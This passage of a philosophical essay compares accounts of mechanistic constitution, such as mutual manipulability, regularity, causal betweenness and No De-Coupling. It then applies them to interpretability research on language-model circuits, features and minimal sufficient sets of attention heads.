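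Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard causal test instead. The experimenter keeps the background stable, holds Ω fixed and changes the input to see whether the output changes. In the invented system, the output never changes, so Φ is not a constituent.

This counterexample depends on the background changing between experiments. If the experimenter leaves the input off while stimulating Φ, no single value of Δ allows all three experiments to succeed. Craver and colleagues could therefore block the counterexample by requiring the same background throughout, as the standard test does. This would be a small change to their account, but the requirement might be hard to meet in a laboratory that silences neurons in anaesthetised animals and records from them in waking ones.

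The third reading comes from Craver and colleagues' own example. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the two crank arms and lets it turn. The input is pushing on the pedals and the output is the bicycle's forward motion. The bracket is a *standing condition*, something that must be in place for the process to run but does not change as it runs. Craver and colleagues count it as a constituent because they take it to be part of an event between the pedalling and the moving. They add that every mechanism they know of needs stable structures like this.

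Baumgartner and Casini reply that this places the bracket between the two in time but not in the causal order. Pedalling makes no difference to the bracket, so no causal path leads from the pedals through the bracket to the motion. Including the bracket would mean counting as a constituent anything that modifies the path's effect, as well as anything on the path. But gravity, air temperature and the friction of the road also affect how far a push on the pedals moves a bicycle, so they would all be constituents of cycling. One could exclude them by requiring that a standing condition be part of the bicycle, but this would bring back the system with a boundary, which Craver and colleagues had removed because they thought it caused much of the trouble with the 2007 test.

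### Coupling that no cause can break

Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, had already proposed a different solution in 2017. Their *No De-Coupling theory* turns the impossibility of surgical interventions on a whole into the definition of constitution. In the 2025 version, Φ₁ is a constituent of Ψ if and only if some set of variables V contains Ψ and a group of activities {Φ₁, …, Φₙ} that meets four conditions:

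- **Parthood.** Whenever the activities in the group occur together, they are a part, in space and time, of an occurrence of Ψ.
- **Coupling.** Anything in V that causes Ψ also causes one or more of the group's activities, along a separate path.
- **Minimality.** No activity can be removed from the group without breaking the coupling.
- **No de-coupling.** The coupling survives however many further variables one adds to V.

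The last condition makes the coupling a fact about the world, not just about the variables someone has chosen to study. Researchers can support it only by adding new causes of the phenomenon and repeatedly finding that each one changes at least one member of the group. Even under ideal conditions, no single experiment can settle the matter, and Baumgartner and Casini acknowledge that preferring a model with constitution to one without is ultimately a pragmatic choice.

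Baumgartner and Casini's theory, like Harbecke's definition, combines spatial overlap with minimality, but the two apply minimality to different conditions. After removing an activity, Harbecke asks whether the rest still guarantee the phenomenon, while Baumgartner and Casini ask whether some cause can now change the phenomenon without changing any of the rest.

The two accounts differ on the invented system in which Ψ occurs when A occurs together with B, C or both, while D is idle. Harbecke's minimal sufficient conditions are {A, B} and {A, C}. Neither pair is coupled to Ψ. For example, when A is on and B is off, switching on C produces Ψ without changing A or B. The coupled group is {A, B, C}, which is not a minimal sufficient condition, because it would still be sufficient without B or without C. On both accounts, A, B and C are constituents and D is not, but the constituents are grouped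 differently. Harbecke's sets show which combinations are enough for Ψ, and the coupled group shows every place where someone could act on Ψ.

However, minimality of coupling has an awkward consequence for causal chains. Anything that changes the worm's retreat, such as a lighter tap or a silenced neuron, also changes what the muscles do, so the muscles' contraction is coupled to the retreat by itself. Adding the touch neurons would be redundant, so on a literal reading they are not constituents. They would qualify only if something could change the retreat through them without changing what the muscles do.

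One could repair this by requiring each cause to reach some activity in the group without first passing through a part outside it. A tap reaches the muscles through the touch neurons, so the group would have to include the touch neurons. The repair seems natural, but it also affects what the theory implies about the bicycle.

### Interventions with one target on each level

The horizontally surgical interventions that Baumgartner and Casini developed with Krickel are less demanding, since a single one could be enough to identify a constituent. Woodward had already allowed an intervention on a whole to change the parts on which it supervenes. But Baumgartner and colleagues point out that a researcher would have to know which parts those are before deciding whether an intervention was permissible, and a theory of constitution is supposed to provide exactly this knowledge. Their own definition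 avoids the circle. An intervention on a part's activity Φ with respect to Ψ is horizontally surgical if and only if:

1. It causes Φ.
2. If it changes both Φ and Ψ, the two changes are simultaneous.
3. It directly causes at most one activity on each level below Ψ's.

If such an intervention can change both Φ and Ψ, and Φ lies within Ψ, then Φ is a constituent. Baumgartner and colleagues prove this from the assumption that a phenomenon never changes without some constituent changing on each lower level. They are tempted to make the condition necessary as well, which would turn it into a full definition, but they don't commit to that.

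They illustrate the second and third clauses with an amplifier that has two heat sinks. One draws heat from the first transistor. Applying a voltage changes the amplifier's gain and warms this heat sink, but the warming comes later, so the second clause excludes this heat sink. The other heat sink is broken and detached from its transistor. A hammer blow could smash both it and the first transistor, changing the heat sink and the gain at the same moment. The third clause excludes this case because the hammer strikes two parts on the same level.

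Kistler argues that real mechanisms almost never satisfy the third clause. He first considers chains. When an experimenter touches the worm to start its retreat, the touch directly affects only the first neurons in the chain. It affects everything later only indirectly, so only those first neurons can count as constituents.

One reply to this objection is that an experimenter could put an electrode straight onto a motor neuron while the worm is already retreating. The definition represents the whole retreat by one variable with no times attached, so it doesn't settle whether the retreat changes at the same moment as the neuron. Kistler assumes that an intervention on the phenomenon must act on its first stage. Without that assumption, his objection shows that the definition must be more specific about time, but not that it cannot apply to later links.

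His objection from parallel activities is harder to answer. Several neurons respond to a harsh touch at once, though a researcher might still use an electrode to intervene on just one of them. But each neuron contains many channel molecules of the same type, and it fires by many of them changing shape together. An intervention on a single neuron therefore directly changes many activities on the next level down, which the third clause forbids. One could describe the opening of all the channels as a single activity, but the definition would then need a rule about grouping. Without such a rule, someone could also describe the smashing of the heat sink and the transistor as a single activity. Baumgartner and colleagues assume that researchers will not use artificial groupings, and acknowledge that the field has no explicit criterion for identifying them.

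Kistler also observes that neuroscientists change one thing and measure another a few milliseconds later, rather than looking for simultaneous changes. This method provides evidence of causation. Horizontal surgicality may still be useful for a simple device with few parts, but it would be hard to apply to a brain.

### Two kidneys, a bracket and a heart

In the first case, the system is a person whose kidneys usually work together to regulate how concentrated the blood is, though either can do it alone. In the second, it is a bicycle whose bottom bracket supports the spindle while someone pedals. In the third, it is a volunteer whose heart beats while they complete words from their first letters, a task psychologists use to study memory.

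The table treats Craver's 2007 test as a full definition and leaves out the requirement in Harbecke's regularity definition that constituents fill the whole region of the phenomenon. It labels a verdict "stated" if the account's own authors give it, and "derived" if it follows from the definition but they do not give it.

| Account | Is each kidney a constituent? | Is the bracket a constituent? | Is the heartbeat a constituent? |
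|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial overlap alone | Yes (derived) | Yes (derived) | Yes (derived) |
| Mutual manipulability | Yes, if the experimenter stops the other kidney compensating (derived) | No (derived) | No (stated) |
| Regularity definition | Yes (derived) | Yes, if some of the cases compared lack a working bracket (derived) | Yes, if some of the cases compared lack a heartbeat (derived) |
| Causal betweenness | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes, by the same reasoning as for the bracket (derived) |
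| No De-Coupling | Yes (stated) | No, as a standing condition (stated) | No, on a literal reading (derived) |

All five accounts can count both kidneys as constituents, though some do so less easily. Under mutual manipulability, removing one kidney changes nothing unless the experimenter also prevents the other from compensating. Craver and colleagues admit that their inhibition experiment fails for the same reason, but they count the kidneys anyway because they treat experiments only as evidence of betweenness. They also suggest that Mackie's INUS conditions may help with redundancy, and in Harbecke's version they do. Each kidney, together with the rest of the machinery, is enough to regulate the blood, so each belongs to a minimal sufficient condition. The case is harder for Couch's version when both kidneys are working, because neither is then necessary.

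No De-Coupling handles the kidneys differently. Damage to the left kidney would disturb the regulation of the blood if the right one were already out of action, so a group that omitted the left kidney could miss that cause. The same is true of the right kidney. Baumgartner and Casini leave open whether the two kidneys belong to the same minimal group or to different ones.

The accounts disagree about the bracket. Mutual manipulability excludes it because pedalling doesn't change it, although damage to the bracket would affect the ride. Under the regularity definition, the bracket belongs to a minimal sufficient condition, because the turning of the pedals, an intact chain and a working bracket are part of a set that is enough for the bicycle to move, but not enough without the bracket. This result holds only if the comparison includes some bicycles whose bracket is missing or seized. If every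 bicycle has a working one, the bracket is part of what Mackie called the causal field, the background against which the researcher looks for sufficient conditions.

Baumgartner and Casini say that No De-Coupling excludes the bracket because it is statistically independent of the bicycle's movement and shares no causes with it. That reason looks mistaken. Rust that stiffens the bracket also slows the bicycle, so the two share a cause. The bracket is independent of the pedalling, not of the movement.

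Baumgartner and Casini could make a better case for excluding the bracket by appealing to minimality. Whatever slows the bicycle through the bracket also slows the wheels, so a group that contains the wheels doesn't need the bracket. The same reasoning, however, excluded the worm's touch neurons. If they adopt the repair that brings the touch neurons back, the bracket has to be in the group too, because rust affects the wheels only by first affecting the bracket. It is hard to see how the four conditions could exclude the bracket and still keep the early links of a chain.

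The heartbeat raises the same problem. Craver excluded it in 2007 as a background condition. In the 2021 account, the heartbeat is part of what happens between reading the letters and completing the word, so the argument for the bracket applies to it too. Under No De-Coupling, a stopped heart also changes the brain's activity, so a group that contains the brain's activity doesn't need the heart. This exclusion depends on the literal reading, as it does for the bracket.

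### Whether a standing condition can be a constituent

The accounts in the table disagree mostly about whether a constituent must respond to the input. The bracket and the heartbeat both make a difference to the output, but neither responds to the input. An account that requires a response to the input therefore excludes both, while one that requires only a contribution to the output includes both if they lie within the system. Causal betweenness is unstable because its definition requires a response to the input, but the accompanying verdict on the bracket relies only on a contribution to the output.

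Kistler argues for including standing conditions. He thinks philosophers have excluded them because of an old prejudice that only changes can be causes, and that researchers can discover them by the same experiments that reveal active constituents. Rejecting the prejudice is reasonable, since the absence of a bracket can explain why a bicycle doesn't move. But his claim about experiments conflicts with his own criterion, which requires an experiment to show that the input affects the constituent at a later time. No experiment could show this for the bracket, so he would have to drop the requirement for standing conditions and rely on inhibition experiments and location.

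If a constituent need not respond to the input, location matters more, because something else has to keep gravity and the weather out of the explanation. The most obvious candidate is the boundary of the system, which includes the bicycle's bracket but excludes gravity and the road. A philosopher who requires constituents to respond to the input has less need of the boundary, because neither gravity nor the bracket responds to pedalling, so the requirement already excludes both. This is why Craver and colleagues could do without spatial parthood until they counted the bracket as a constituent.

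Many people would probably prefer to include the bracket in an explanation of cycling and leave the heart out of an explanation of memory. None of the five accounts gives both answers when applied the same way to both cases. One difference is that the heart sustains almost everything a person does, while the bracket serves only the pedals. But none of the definitions includes how many other phenomena depend on the same part.

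Ylikoski's method of comparison does not separate the two cases by itself either. A mechanic who compares a working bicycle with one whose bracket has seized will cite the bracket to explain the difference. If a volunteer stops completing words because of a cardiac arrest, a doctor will likewise cite the heart. The bracket seems more relevant than the heart only if we imagine a broken bicycle but a healthy volunteer.

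## Choosing the behaviour and the parts in a neural network

A researcher needs to define a language model's behaviour precisely before asking which parts of the network are relevant to it. "Closing brackets correctly", for example, could mean closing one bracket in a line of code or forty nested ones in a page of algebra. It could also mean that the right bracket is the model's most probable next symbol, or only that it is fairly probable.

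### Inputs, a measure and a threshold

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that explains neural networks by their internal workings. According to the survey, researchers often define a capability by a dataset of queries that exercise it, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the network's performance on that dataset. Others explain the output for one query at a time. The choice between a dataset and a single query resembles the one between Harbecke's types and Couch's particular occasions.

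After choosing a dataset, researchers must still decide how to measure success. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, gave language models two-digit sums such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =". One can measure success by *accuracy*, the share of sums for which the right answer is the model's most probable continuation, or by the probability of the right answer. Suppose that silencing a component lowers the probability of "110" from 0.9 to 0.6. "110" is still the most probable continuation, so accuracy doesn't change despite the large drop in probability. Li and Subramani use the logarithm of the probability to find components and accuracy to test them.

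Choosing a behaviour also requires a performance threshold, because a network can perform a task badly. In one experiment, one of the models got 51 per cent of the answers right on a true-or-false logic task, about what guessing would achieve. Removing the components that supposedly mattered did roughly as much harm as removing random ones. This result is not evidence of a robust mechanism for logic, because there was hardly any successful behaviour to explain.

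Choosing the inputs also involves choosing a comparison, as with Ylikoski's laptops. Researchers commonly score a component by comparing its activation on an ordinary input with its activation on a *corrupted* one, altered just enough to change the right answer. In one of Li and Subramani's multiple-choice tasks, a passage gives the colours of some objects and a question asks for the colour of one of them. The corrupted input keeps the passage and the question but lists the possible answers in a different order.

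These models compute their activations at each word from that word and the ones before it, so their activations on the passage are the same for both inputs. The scoring formula multiplies the difference between the two activations by an estimate of its effect, and here the difference is zero. What a component does while processing the passage therefore adds nothing to its score, even though the model could not answer without the passage. The resulting circuit explains more about how the model matches an answer to its letter than about how it stores an object's colour. To study the storage, a researcher would need a corrupted input with different colours.

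Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that behaviour can still help identify a network's algorithm after these choices are made. Researchers often contrast mechanistic with behavioural work because many algorithms can compute the same function, so a network's success at a task doesn't show which one it uses. But different algorithms may fail in different places, so behaviour still limits the possibilities. For example, one network might close brackets by counting how many are open, and another by finding the most recent unmatched one. Both succeed when all the brackets are round. If the text mixes round and square brackets, a count alone doesn't determine which kind to close, so errors there would point to the counting algorithm before anyone had examined an activation.

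Unexpected behaviour can also change what needs explaining. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers traced this to neurons sensitive to both images and text. If they had tested CLIP only on photographs without writing, they would have had little reason to look for such neurons.

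### What "inside" can mean

Once the behaviour is chosen, the spatial-overlap procedure would list everything that happens inside the network while it produces that behaviour. It is clear what "inside" means for a worm, but for a network the word could mean at least three things.

The most literal location for a part of a neural network is a place on a computer chip. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, assumes that a network's neurons are mathematical abstractions of parts of the underlying hardware. He also notes that computers usually simulate neurons by multiplying arrays of numbers, and that each neuron has its own physical unit only on unusual chips. On an ordinary chip, the same arithmetic units compute one neuron after another. Two attention heads with different effects may use the same transistors, and a second copy of the network may run on another machine.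 Physical location can show that an activity took place in this computer during this run, but it doesn't distinguish one part of the network from another.

Researchers therefore usually locate a component in the *computational graph*, a diagram whose nodes are steps of the computation and whose arrows show where each result goes next. Most language models are *transformers*. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads followed by an *MLP block* (short for multilayer perceptron), a set of neurons that transforms the activations at each position in the text separately. Every head and block takes its input from a running total, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to that total. If h₀ is the set of numbers that encodes a word at the start, then after L layers the total at that word is

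h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where Attnₖ and MLPₖ are what the heads and the MLP block of layer k add. Any component can affect any later one through this total, even one many layers away.

The graph doesn't depend on the hardware, and it puts the steps in order. But if "inside" means lying between the input and the output, nearly every component is inside, because each adds a term to the sum from which the model computes its output. One exception is the last MLP block's computation at earlier words, which cannot affect the next word because no later attention head carries information from those words to the final one. Some models also have layers with many alternative blocks and use only a few for each word, so the unused blocks add nothing to the sum for that word.

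Features are harder to locate than components. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of a network's activations, the simplest being a direction. In a layer with two neurons, the activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane. One feature might be the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another the direction (0.8, −0.6). Both features then use both neurons at the same time, in different proportions. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, large networks encode many more features than they have neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, but they can arise even when the features don't outnumber the neurons.

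If two features occupy all the neurons of a layer, they share a location completely, like the statue and its clay. Each is part of the other by location, so Harbecke could not use size to give constitution a direction. In the residual stream, even which neurons a feature occupies depends on the choice of coordinates. Nothing there singles out the individual axes, as Barez and colleagues explain, so one can rotate the coordinates and preserve the computation. A suitable rotation turns the feature (0.6, 0.8), which occupies two axes, into (1, 0), which occupies one. Inside an MLP block the axes do matter, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

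The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use it both for something in the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the item in the network the *vehicle* of a representation and the property its *content*. Only vehicles can be inside a network, so only they are candidate constituents.

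Overlap excludes the training run and the person who typed the prompt on any of these readings. It excludes more when most parts are usually inactive. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that researchers train to redescribe a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large stock. For the model Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani used autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer, of which roughly 100 are active on an average word. Since an inactive feature adds nothing to the sum, requiring features to be active excludes more than 99 per cent of them.

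However, this is mostly due to the choice of parts. The autoencoder's training penalised it for using many features at once, and the same activations are far less sparse in their original coordinates. Even a hundred features in each of 26 layers, for every word of the prompt, is too many for an explanation of bracket closing. To shorten the list further, researchers have to change some activations, or keep only some of them as in tests of sufficiency, and see what happens to the behaviour.

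### Whether a network has a mechanism

The discussion so far has assumed that networks have mechanisms and parts in the philosophers' sense. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by working out their *functional organisation*, meaning which components matter and how they act together. They are interested in the structure that emerges in training rather than the one programmers specified, so a component may be any unit or structure that serves a specific function, including a circuit or a pattern across many neurons.

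Their main example is a circuit for detecting curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues traced it through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. To test whether the neurons detected curves in general or only a few particular curved objects, they used artificial curves with different fills and colours. They also set a network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred, and found that its neurons responded much as the originals did.

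Kästner and Crook anticipate the objection that networks cannot be decomposed because their functions are distributed. They grant that functions may not correspond to neurons or layers, but they regard decomposability as a matter of degree and hold that only experiments on a given network can determine how decomposable it is. That seems right, but it reverses the order of the overlap procedure. Biologists had a list of the worm's cells before they knew which ones the retreat depended on. If a component is by definition something that serves a function, nobody can list the components before finding out what they do, and there can be no idle components to exclude.

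Another objection is that a network is too abstract to be a mechanism. Craver's standard of completeness covers the physical structure of the parts as well as their activities, but computer scientists describe a network as a set of mathematical operations that many different machines could carry out. Rabiza replies that such a description still limits what the machine can be like, since its physical parts must be able to vary in enough ways and respond reliably to differences. He therefore considers the description a *mechanism sketch*, which omits some of the structure on purpose. He also argues that computing systems are *functional mechanisms*, whose parts have the function of manipulating symbols according to rules. Following Gualtiero Piccinini, he compares them to a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. One can explain its computations by its tape and processing device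 even if nobody builds it.

The reply about sketches is the stronger one, since biologists also omit structure that doesn't matter to their question. The Turing machine is a less helpful comparison because its definition gives its parts positions. The tape has squares, and the device moves along them one at a time. Neurons and heads have positions in the graph, but two features in the same layer have the same position, so if features are parts, it is mainly because of what they do.

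In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that certain neural networks are good mechanistic models *of brains*. They require a description that is abstract but detailed enough to be "runnable", and a mapping from model to brain that follows the principles neuroscientists use to map one animal's brain onto another's. A network could meet both requirements even if nobody knew which of its features produced a given output, so their argument doesn't establish what a network's parts are. The requirement that a description be runnable is still useful because it limits how much an explanation may omit.

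Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also want runnable explanations. By their definition, an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it is "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Roughly, it must concern the network itself, describe what really happens in it, trace the causes step by step and be capable of turning out wrong. They regard the hardware and the matrix multiplications as the network's implementation, and they think researchers know nearly everything about that implementation but don't know the algorithm.

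Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways a proposed algorithm can fit a network. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Suppose a network never makes a mistake on text with only round brackets. An algorithm that counts the open brackets and one that finds the latest unmatched bracket are both behaviourally faithful to it, but at most one of them matches what its layers compute. Position in the graph can therefore be evidence against a proposed algorithm, but it doesn't show which of a layer's many activations belong to the right algorithm.

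They also argue that a network has a single ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They cite *feature splitting*, in which the number of features researchers find, and how fine-grained those features are, depends on how they set up a sparse autoencoder. Williams and colleagues think this may not be a defect, though researchers often treat it as one because they have no principled way to choose among the results. Biologists, they point out, study both cells and the molecules in them. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

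These positions are compatible if the coarse parts consist of the fine ones and the same account of a behaviour is true at both levels, as with a neuron and its ion channels. The disagreement is serious if two ways of dividing the same network into parts support different conclusions about how it performs a task.

### Coarse parts and fine parts

Li and Subramani provide evidence that this happens. They studied five language models of about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. The tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, the questions about colours, easy science questions, difficult science questions, and *indirect object identification*, which is completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Anna gave the book to" with the right name.

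They divided each model in two ways. The coarse parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, of which a model has between 234 and 1,188. The fine parts were the individual neurons in the MLP blocks, of which it has between 229,376 and 350,208. For each division, the procedure was as follows:

1. Score every part on each of 1,000 examples of a task, by estimating how much the output would change if the part's activation came from the corrupted input instead. The highest-scoring 10 per cent are the circuit for that example.
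2. Form the *task circuit* from the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits.
3. Measure *consistency*, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.
4. Measure *specificity* on 200 new examples. Set the task circuit's activations to zero and record how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses. Then subtract the average loss on the same task from doing this to the other five tasks' circuits.

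If, for example, zeroing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 80 points, and zeroing the other circuits lowers it by 50 on average, the *specificity gap* is 30 points. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods throughout, EAP-IG and RelP. Both approximate the effect of swapping activations without running the model separately for each part.

| Parts | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (mean, in points) |
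|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When the parts are coarse, a model appears to use much the same ones for every example of a task, but also for every other task. When the parts are neurons, each task appears to have its own, but few of them recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced activations with their average value instead of zero.

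The size of the circuits partly explains the coarse result. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks among its 234 coarse parts, and the top 10 per cent is 24 parts. Under EAP-IG, almost all of these were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 share at least 22, so circuits of this kind could hardly differ between tasks, and silencing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on most tasks. RelP selected more attention heads, and with it the two Gemma models had specificity gaps of about 13 points. But in the two Llama models and the Qwen model, the gap was close to zero under RelP too, so EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks doesn't fully explain the lack of specificity.

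In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six task circuits under EAP-IG. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Like the volunteer's heart, these parts serve many other activities, and specificity comes close to measuring this. A shared part can still be a constituent. For example, a worm may use the same muscle to retreat and to turn, and the muscle helps to make up both movements. Li and Subramani suggest that networks may generalise by reusing the same operations for many tasks.

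Low consistency doesn't disqualify a neuron either, because on a regularity account a phenomenon can have many minimal sufficient conditions. A neuron that matters for only a few sums could still be a constituent of addition, but step 2 would remove it from the task circuit. Li and Subramani found a clear case of this problem when they repeated the experiments on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders. For indirect object identification, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits, yet setting them all to zero left accuracy at 100 per cent. When they instead set each example's own highest-scoring features to zero, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the template of the sentence, while those that select the name differ from example to example. Perhaps "indirect object identification"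 covers several phenomena at this level of detail, and a narrower set of inputs would give a more consistent circuit.

In Gemma-2-2B, features were much like neurons in specificity and consistency. Their specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy, against 29.7 per cent for neurons, and their average consistency was 17.3 per cent, against 9.4 per cent. Much of the difference in consistency came from the addition task. But the feature circuits had only about a tenth as many members as the neuron circuits. Larger models or tasks that take several steps, which Li and Subramani did not test, might show a different pattern.

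The scoring method also affects which parts are included in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts in both by the number in at least one. For coarse parts, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A list of the heads and MLP blocks that a model uses for addition may therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

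## Finding minimal sufficient sets of components in a neural network

Li and Subramani scored components one at a time, but those scores don't show which components are jointly sufficient. Two attention heads may each have little effect alone but a large effect together. Minimal sufficient conditions are combinations, so finding them in a network requires testing sets of components. This is easier in a network than in a worm, because Harbecke's method requires every combination of the tested activities to occur at least once, and a researcher can produce any combination of activations in a network by overwriting them.

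### From candidate components to minimal sets

Once the researcher has settled on a behaviour and a way to divide the network, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the candidate components, such as the attention heads with the largest individual effects.
2. Choose the intervention that will serve as the test of a set.
3. Choose a success threshold, such as 90 per cent of inputs.
4. Search for sets that pass.
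5. Test every smaller set drawn from a set that passes. If they all fail, the set is minimal. To show that it is also the smallest, test every set with fewer members, including sets drawn from the other candidates.

Researchers use two main kinds of intervention, and "sufficient" means something different in each. In an *ablation* test, they replace the activations of everything outside the set with zero or with their average values. If the network still behaves as before, the set can produce the behaviour without help from the other candidates. In an *interchange* test, they run the network on one input but give the components in the set the activations they have on a second input, the *donor*. If the network now gives the donor's answer, the set can switch the answer while everything else keeps running.

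### The indirect-object task

Much of the work on circuits uses indirect-object identification, one of the six tasks that Li and Subramani gave their models. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to continue with "Mary", which is the indirect object of "gave" and the name that appears only once in the prompt.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. Their circuit has 26 heads, according to the *Case Study* on Mechanistic Validity, a website about evaluating circuit claims. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. The *S-inhibition heads* ("S" is for "subject", here John) then steer later heads away from that name, and the *name-mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output. To test a head,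 Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changed.

This was one of the first detailed circuits for a task in ordinary language, but it was unclear whether all 26 heads were needed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) introduced statistical tests for such questions, including one for minimality, and applied them to six circuits from the literature. Circuits built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

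### Two minimal sets, one of them smallest

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has five candidate heads and the threshold is 90 per cent. Interchange tests give these results:

| Set of heads | Success rate | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 41% | No |
| {2} | 38% | No |
| {1, 2} | 93% | Yes |
| {3, 4} | 72% | No |
| {3, 5} | 66% | No |
| {4, 5} | 70% | No |
| {3, 4, 5} | 94% | Yes |

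Each of heads 3, 4 and 5 also fails alone, and so does any mixed set that contains neither {1, 2} nor {3, 4, 5}, such as {1, 3, 4}. Both passing sets are therefore minimal, and the network switches its answer if the donor's activations are in heads 1 and 2, or in heads 3, 4 and 5. Under the regularity definition, all five heads are candidate constituents.

A researcher looking for the smallest sufficient set would test the five single heads and the ten pairs, find {1, 2} and stop, missing the other minimal set, {3, 4, 5}. Finding that set takes seven more tests, one for each group of three that doesn't contain {1, 2}. No larger set needs testing, because each one contains {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5} and so cannot be minimal.

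Searching for the smallest set is reasonable for finding a short description of one way to control the network, but it is the wrong way to list the constituents, because a head is still a constituent even when another, smaller group performs the same function.

The result also depends on the threshold. At 93.5 per cent, {1, 2} fails and {3, 4, 5} passes. Heads 1 and 2 then drop off the list unless they belong to a larger minimal set, even though the network has not changed.

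### Every subset of fourteen heads

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small and on five models with the same architecture. The five were trained the same way except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements of training.

Each test used a pair of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. If the base prompt was the sentence about John giving Mary a drink, the donor prompt had Mary giving the drink, so its right answer was "John". He and colleagues took the outputs of a set of heads at the last word of the donor prompt and put them into the run on the base prompt. The test succeeded if the model then preferred "John" to "Mary".

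For each model, they first swapped each head individually and kept the 14 that moved the preference furthest towards the donor's answer. They then tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of those heads, including the empty one, on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which took about 33.6 million interventions per model. The table gives the success rate of the best set within each size limit, and the size of the smallest set that passes.

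| Model | One head | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Smallest at 90% | Smallest at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 98.2% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 2 | 2 |

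At the 90 per cent threshold, the smallest sufficient set has three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. To check for smaller sets that include heads outside the 14, He and colleagues also tested all 144 heads singly and in all 10,296 pairs. In GPT-2 small no pair did better than 46.6 per cent, and in each of the other models exactly one pair reached 90 per cent. The sizes at this threshold are therefore exact for these prompts. But nobody tested all 487,344 possible groups of three in GPT-2 small, so it may have minimal sets that include heads outside the 14.

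All six models choose the right name at least 98.9 per cent of the time, so you can't tell from their accuracy how many heads carry the answer. He and colleagues found the same thing in 30 small networks, each with six hidden units, which they had trained to report whether a string of digits contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were always right, but at the 90 per cent threshold ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

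I would put less weight on the contrast between three heads and two.

The five seed models differ from OpenAI's model in the text they were trained on, as well as by chance in training. The seed models also differ from one another at the 95 per cent threshold, where three need two heads and two need three. But these counts depend on small margins. At a threshold of 91 per cent, GPT-2 small would need four of its 14 heads instead of three, and two of the seed models would need three instead of two. Over the second half of seed 21's training, the success rate of its best pair of heads varied between 93.7 and 96.3 per cent, so the number of heads it needed at 95 per cent went from two to three and back, while its accuracy hardly changed.

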